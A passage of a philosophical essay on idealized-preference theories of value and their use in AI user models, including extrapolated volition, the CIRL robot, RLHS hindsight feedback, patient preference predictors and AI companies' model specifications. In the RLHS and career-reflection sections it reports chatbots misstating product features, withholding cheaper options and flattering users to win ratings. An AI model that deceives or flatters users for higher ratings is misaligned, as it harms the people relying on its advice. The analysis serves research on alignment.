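Christiano later worried that the definition relies on people very unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions or at least different ones from ours. He explored a version that relies instead on people in possible futures of the real world, living under their AI's protection. Ideally, they would say what they want their future to be like without suspecting that they were helping to define a goal. But they would have their own interests. Someone who realized that an early decision had been a mistake might not want to report it, because if the AI avoided the mistake, a different future would follow and she would never exist. Her reluctance would come from her position as a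 judge, not from what would be good for people now.

Another way to limit this influence is to separate the idealized person's values from her information. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers defining a world's utility as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. The AI then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, based on its own knowledge.

This formula gives the right answer about Ana, unlike the simple advice model. Reflection would not change the values Ana gives the outcomes. If the AI knows no more than she does, testing has an expected utility of 9 and guessing only 5, so it will arrange the test. If the AI knows that drug X suits her, it can give her X, for a utility of 10. The formula also gets Jill's case right, since the safe drug has a far higher expected utility than the gamble.

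With the formula, we no longer have to explain why A+ should know what is in the petrol drinker's glass but not which drug suits Ana. A+ supplies only the values, and whoever is acting supplies the information. An AI that can smell petrol will warn the man, and one that can't tell the drugs apart will send Ana for a test. But this is a rule for helping people, not a definition of what they want. The values also still depend on how reflection changes the person reflecting. If it fills her with disgust or contempt, those feelings will affect how she rates worlds.

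### What extrapolated people would agree on

Yudkowsky's proposal concerns all of humankind, so it faces the difficulty of getting idealized people to agree, in addition to the difficulties with idealizing each person. Southwood's theory of wrongness raises a similar problem. It relies on the code that perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by, and Suikkanen objected that these deliberators would leave out a rule against coercion because they never coerce one another.

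Southwood gives two replies. First, people who never coerce anyone now might change, and a rule could make them less likely ever to be tempted. Second, rules can express what a community values as well as influence how its members behave. A community where torture is very unlikely may still want a rule against it because of what the rule conveys about the status of persons.

Suikkanen thinks the appeal to expression probably avoids the conditional fallacy, but he asks who is expressing something. If actual people express something by claiming that their ideal versions would adopt the rule, then right and wrong depend on commitments those people happen to have. If the ideal deliberators express something, we need a reason to believe they would do so, other than that the theory requires it. Suikkanen doubts that we could know what they would want to express without relying on our own moral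 views.

Southwood's first reply is more convincing, since very good people can still foresee that their descendants may be worse. 

Neither philosopher was writing about AI, and neither has endorsed applying their exchange to extrapolated people. If an AI followed the moral code that extrapolated people would adopt for themselves, Suikkanen's objection would apply directly. People who had become kinder and wiser together might have no rule against coercion, so the AI would have no reason to protect us from it. If the AI instead did what those people would want done for us, they would know that we coerce one another and would have good reason to want a rule against it. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced his starting point would include a bill of rights.

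Suikkanen's worry about expression is also less serious here, because an AI meant to serve humankind's wants should depend on the commitments people happen to have.

Even on the advice reading, a subtler problem remains: extrapolation may weaken a wish without reversing it. Yudkowsky suggested that agreement should reflect the strength of people's wishes as well as their number, so that a strong preference of 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. Later in the same essay, he demoted these rules from a fixed part of the starting point to a possible feature of a good outcome. Suppose 80 per cent of actual people oppose coercion with a strength of 10, for a total of 800. After generations without coercion, their extrapolated selves might still oppose it, but only with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 40. A 5 per cent minority who favoured it with a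 strength of 10 would then outweigh them, with 50, even though the majority's advice would still be right.

Suikkanen's treatment of a related case suggests a remedy. Rick lies, cheats and steals, but he wants to be better and sees a poster for a course in virtue. A code designed for worlds where everyone is already virtuous would contain no instruction to take it. Suikkanen therefore compares each code together with the moral teaching it requires, assuming the level of acceptance that the teaching would actually achieve. Designers could likewise have extrapolated people choose rules for a population in which many will break them, and weigh the rules by what is at stake for that population.

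Extrapolated people might also turn out worse than we hope. Arbital considers a future in which 90 per cent of them would happily let people own artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approve or reject the extrapolated volition of everyone, with a fallback that excludes any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others if it had the power. If an extrapolated person worries about this check, the AI is to extrapolate her with the worry deleted. This directly tries to stop the idealized person's situation from affecting what she wants, and it is reasonable because only extrapolated people face the check.

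Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in bargaining among extrapolated people. In Bostrom's original parliament, each member has a chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up almost the whole future to avoid it.

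### How much authority to give an idealized self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned whether idealized selves can provide the standard these proposals seem to need. He challenges the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealizing procedure, though he had treated a view like this as his best guess about the nature of value. Different procedures may lead the same person to different values. Asking which procedure her idealized self would choose may not settle the matter, because the answer depends on which idealized self she asks.

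Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, no idealized self has special authority over what a person should value. People can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can decide how far to defer to imagined versions of themselves. But a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become, because she also has to create that self through her own choices.

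Yudkowsky had a similar concern about relying on extrapolation. He thought people should invent their own philosophies, because if they only ever consulted their extrapolated volitions, the extrapolation might yield only the conclusion that they should consult their extrapolated volitions.

Carlsmith's conclusion poses a bigger problem for the designer of an AI than for an individual. An individual can consult several imagined selves and give each a little weight, but a designer has to choose a procedure before the AI can predict its result. Yudkowsky would have allowed programmers about three attempts at a definition, though he thought even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy before trying again. If reasonable procedures give different results, even three attempts give the programmers some control over the answer.

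Yudkowsky has narrowed his ambitions for the proposal. Arbital presents it as an ideal goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are very confident that they can give it complicated goals, and says that the first such system should have a limited task instead. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg about the parliament and added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try to implement extrapolated volition anyway, even if they had a long time to think about it.

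## Models of informed or reflective users in AI systems

Extrapolated volition would change people a great deal before asking what they want. Existing and proposed AI systems involve much smaller changes. In one training method, customers rate a chatbot after they see how its advice turned out. Some proposed medical tools predict what an unconscious patient would choose if she could. Two leading AI companies tell their assistants to consider what a user would think on reflection. Each of these involves a user model, an AI system's representation of what a person wants, believes or would choose. A user model is vulnerable to the conditional fallacy to the extent that it changes something the person's actual wants depend on.

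### A robot that fetches coffee

An early version of this idea appears in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. A robot could use it to learn that people want coffee in the morning, but it shouldn't adopt the goal of having coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore gave the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward while learning what the person finds rewarding.

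They described this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and θ, one or more numbers that represent the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ.

A robot that wanted coffee for itself would make a mistake like the example model's, because it would apply one agent's want in another agent's position. A robot that makes coffee for the person is closer to the advice model, because it acts for her in her own situation. The likeness is limited because the robot serves the reward she actually has, not the reward she would have if better informed, so the game contains no idealized self whose wants could differ from hers.

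The game avoids the conditional fallacy by assuming that the human is already well informed. She knows her own preferences, and she and the robot both see the current state of the world at every step. So the game can't represent someone who mistakes petrol for gin or doesn't know whether she would like pineapple.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss what would happen if a robot applied this assumption to ordinary people, but one can infer that it would misinterpret anyone who is trying to learn something. If the robot assumes that a woman already knows which drug suits her, and she pays for a test to find out, it can only conclude that she enjoys tests, and it might arrange more of them.

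The paper does show that a person's situation can change what she does without changing what she wants. In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no information about θ would infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each, because a robot that interprets this choice correctly then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

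### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. People usually give this feedback before they know whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In their alternative, a customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a second model simulates what happens next, and the rater gives feedback after seeing the result.

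They tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In the shopping task, a customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which of three products meets it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

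A large language model played the customers and raters during training. The baseline was the same training with feedback given straight after the conversation. These are the results for one small chatbot model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Score for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
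| After outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model with 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the rating was 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.71 for the hindsight version. The average purchase scores were −0.16 and 0.43 respectively, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64 and 23 per cent.

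This method improves only the rater's knowledge of how the purchase turned out. She judges her own purchase by the requirement she started with, so the method corrects a mistake about means, as telling the man about the petrol does. The experiment also assigned people their requirements, so it couldn't show whether hindsight changes what people want for its own sake.

The theory behind the method also assumes that a rater's preferences never change. Under this assumption, Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead makes nearly the same comparisons as one who sees the whole future. The theory therefore doesn't cover Sidgwick's contented pig, whose way of life has changed his desires. An assistant that could change its users' tastes might earn high hindsight ratings by making those users easier to please.

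Simulated raters also need checking against real ones. In a separate test, 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, and the language model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. Its purchases and other actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for a typical customer with a stated requirement. But a majority vote leaves out people who disagree, and the test did not require the model to predict what someone would come to want after a new experience.

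### Whether hindsight undervalues caution, inquiry and surprise

Someone who knows how a gamble turned out no longer faces the uncertainty that made caution sensible. A hypothetical case, scored with Liang and colleagues' rule, shows how this could affect training. A customer needs an 8K television. Television C costs $1,000 and has 8K resolution. Television B costs $900 and is 80 per cent likely to have it.

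| The chatbot recommends | B has 8K (80%) | B lacks 8K (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

The chatbot should recommend C. But Liang and colleagues train on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two shops. If one shop recommends B and the other C, a rater who knows the outcome and always picks the better result will choose the shop that recommended B 80 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained to win such comparisons would learn to recommend gambles like B. If the rater had compared the shops before learning how B turned out, and both chatbots had been honest about the risk, she would have chosen C every time.

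Real raters don't always pick the better result. In the paper's theory, they choose it with probability σ(βd), where d is how much better it is, β measures how sharply the rater tells results apart, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The cautious shop wins 56 per cent of the comparisons if β is 1, but only 42 per cent if β is 10, because the rater now notices the small saving on B but can't express how much worse an unsuitable television is.

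This mistake comes from recording only which shop did better, and it differs from the one an all-knowing advisor makes. Different raters see different outcomes, so averaging their scores would still put C ahead, by 0.92 to 0.6. Liang and colleagues define their target as the user's expected utility given what the AI knows, which handles uncertainty correctly, as does Christiano's similar formula.

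Their examples show no sign of this problem. In one, the chatbot trained on hindsight warned that the cheapest television might not play 3D films and recommended one that could. Gambles that usually fail would lose most comparisons anyway. The danger is greatest for gambles that usually bring a small gain but occasionally a large loss, and these are the gambles about which people most need cautious advice.

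The experiments don't test whether raters with hindsight undervalue inquiry, because asking the chatbot a question is free and the customer can't pay for further checks. If she could pay the seller $20 to confirm B's resolution, a rater who learned that B was suitable all along might count the $20 as wasted.

Surprise causes less difficulty. Someone looking back on a surprise party has already enjoyed the surprise and can rate it highly, whereas Nate's informed self knows about the party beforehand and no longer wants to go. The designer only has to ask whether the customer was glad she read the detective novel, not whether she would want to start it knowing the ending.

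Raters can also know too little. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information on suitable models at $950 and $770, but told her that only the $950 model was suitable. She bought it, and the interaction scored 0.81. Since she learned only about the machine she had bought, she had no reason to complain. Showing raters the facts about all three products would expose the omission, but it would also show them every gamble that would have paid off.

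### What an incapacitated patient would choose

Doctors and families ask a similar question when a patient can't make her own decisions. On the common interpretation of the substituted judgment standard, whoever decides for her should make the decision she would have made in the circumstances if competent (Phillips and Wendler, 2014). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide accordingly. It cites a systematic review in which the people deciding for patients got the factual question wrong about a third of the time.

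In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a statistical model to predict patients' treatment choices. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they wanted to survey many people about their values and the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as her age, education and religion. Critics replied that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values, not those of people who resemble her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalized version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), this would be a language model trained further on the patient's own digital footprint, such as her social media posts.

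Suppose a delirious patient keeps pulling out her drip, and a nurse wonders whether to put soft mittens on her hands. Taken literally, the standard "what she would decide if she were competent" commits the conditional fallacy, because if she were competent, she wouldn't be delirious and would have no use for mittens. The words "in the circumstances" can prevent this mistake if they mean that a competent version of her decides what should happen to her delirious self, which is the advice model.

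Rid and Wendler's surveys wouldn't need an imaginary competent self, because the people answering are actually competent and say what they would want if they weren't. But their answers can overlook wants that a patient acquires later. Suppose a retired teacher always said that he wouldn't want to be kept alive if he could no longer read. He now has dementia, can't read, and enjoys every afternoon in the garden. The accurate prediction is that his earlier self would refuse antibiotics. He may have judged this life mainly by what it lacks, as Sobel's fully informed advisor does when she looks down on an ordinary life. Even a perfect prediction doesn't settle whether his earlier view or his present enjoyment should count for more.

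Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard of what a patient would have decided if competent gives little or no guidance, because it doesn't specify how competent we should imagine the patient to be. Opposite decisions can therefore meet the standard. For example, a woman with a lifelong terror of surgery might refuse an operation out of fear if she were just competent enough to understand it, but agree to it if she were much better at managing her emotions.

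Better prediction can't fill this gap, because researchers can test a predictor only against what people have actually chosen or said. A patient's answers to a questionnaire when she is calm may differ from what she posted online the night before an operation, so a researcher who chooses which data to use also chooses which version of her to treat as competent.

These discussions in medical ethics come closest to naming the conditional fallacy. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, report that other critics accused the standard of "flawed counterfactual reasoning" and suggested amending it using possible worlds, the imagined alternatives philosophers use to interpret conditionals. Johansson and Broström accept that these amendments may avoid the alleged problem. Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues mention the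 conditional fallacy, so applying it to their designs is an inference from the philosophical debate.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends patient preference predictors by arguing that often no treatment is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient herself would weigh the risks and benefits. A review of the arguments, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises. These are good reasons to collect evidence about what a patient valued, but they don't answer Broström and colleagues, because someone still has to decide which version of her the evidence should represent.

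### What a user would endorse on reflection

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their AI models to behave, and both documents appeal to the idea of a more reflective user. Anthropic's document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), uses this idea to decide when people may rely on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The document treats the case differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in her interest.

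This wording follows the advice model, since the more reflective person judges how much her actual self should rely on Claude, but it doesn't define what users want. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, and warn it against assuming too much about what she "really" wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, has argued elsewhere that no idealized self has special authority over what a person should value.

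OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as one of five core values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for instance, GPT can point this out and help her think, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

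OpenAI's rule treats what a more informed or reflective version of the user would want as evidence of what she wants, but lets the actual user decide. OpenAI's reason is that a model that decides what someone really wants without asking her would replace her judgment with its own. The rule strongly protects against the conditional fallacy, because if GPT wrongly predicts that an informed user would drop some aim, the actual user can still say that she wants to keep it.

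A user who wants to learn by doing presents a harder case than that of the angry email. Suppose Mira is learning to program and her program doesn't work. She wants help, but she also wants to find the mistake herself. A fully informed Mira would already know where the mistake was and have nothing to look for, so an assistant that acted on the informed Mira's wants would just correct the code.

Askell and colleagues' exception covers Mira if she has told Claude that she is trying to learn. If she hasn't, and nothing else indicates it, their example about code suggests that Claude should fix the program for her. Still, "on reflection" works better here than "if fully informed", because Mira can think carefully about why she is learning to program without finding out where the mistake is. A more reflective Mira would therefore still want to look for it.

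OpenAI's wording also mentions relevant information, which in Mira's case could include the location of the mistake. GPT might correctly predict that if she knew the location, she would correct the line and move on. The rule against treating predictions as decisions should prevent GPT from rewriting the program on that basis, but not from telling her which line is wrong. Once GPT has told her, Mira can no longer find the mistake herself, whereas someone warned about an angry email can still send it.

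GPT can avoid this problem by asking Mira whether she wants a hint or the answer. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec already tells GPT to check when it expects that a person might not endorse their own request on reflection, and to seek clarification as needed. That works if GPT recognizes that the information could spoil something Mira wants. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example like Mira's would be more useful.

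Both companies' wording also assumes that a user's reflection has a fairly definite result. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, reports evidence that the result depends on how people reflect. In a randomized trial, people worked through a career reflection program either with an AI agent based on GPT-4o or as a written journaling survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful.

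Harari examined 17,930 turns of conversation from the trial's two studies to find out why. The agent praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter, and almost never challenged them, despite instructions to do so gently. Neither habit was associated with the worse result. The survey had asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful.

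Random assignment provides good evidence that the agent made people more doubtful than the survey did. The evidence about repeated questions is weaker, because the agent pressed people who were already hesitating and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. Doubt is not always a bad result, since some people's career plans deserve it. But if two ways of working through the same program leave people with different commitments, "what she would endorse on reflection" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of reflection. Broström and colleagues found that "what she would decide if competent" is underspecified in the same way.

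### Predicting what people actually choose

A system can avoid modeling idealized users by predicting what people actually choose. It could learn that Mira likes to find her own mistakes, that patients take tests, and that readers avoid hearing how a detective novel ends. But it would also learn that the man who mistakes petrol for gin chooses to drink it, and it would have no basis for stopping him.

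In Liang and colleagues' baseline, simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, yet on average they did worse than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot caused some of their mistakes. In one conversation, it told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its information didn't specify the resolution, and the customer bought the television for that reason.

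Predicting people's actual choices is safest when the system hasn't influenced those choices. A system that predicts how users will respond to its own outputs faces a problem much like the conditional fallacy, because showing someone an output can create the want that the system then attributes to them. For example, a shopper may want a television only because a chatbot has just described it inaccurately.

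Liang and colleagues could detect this damage because they had assigned each customer a requirement and could check the purchase against it. Most users have their own wants, which they may never have stated. A developer can ask them, and can correct plain factual errors, such as a wrong resolution, without predicting what they would want after a long process of improvement. Asking is also the only one of these methods that lets someone like Mira say how much she wants to be told.
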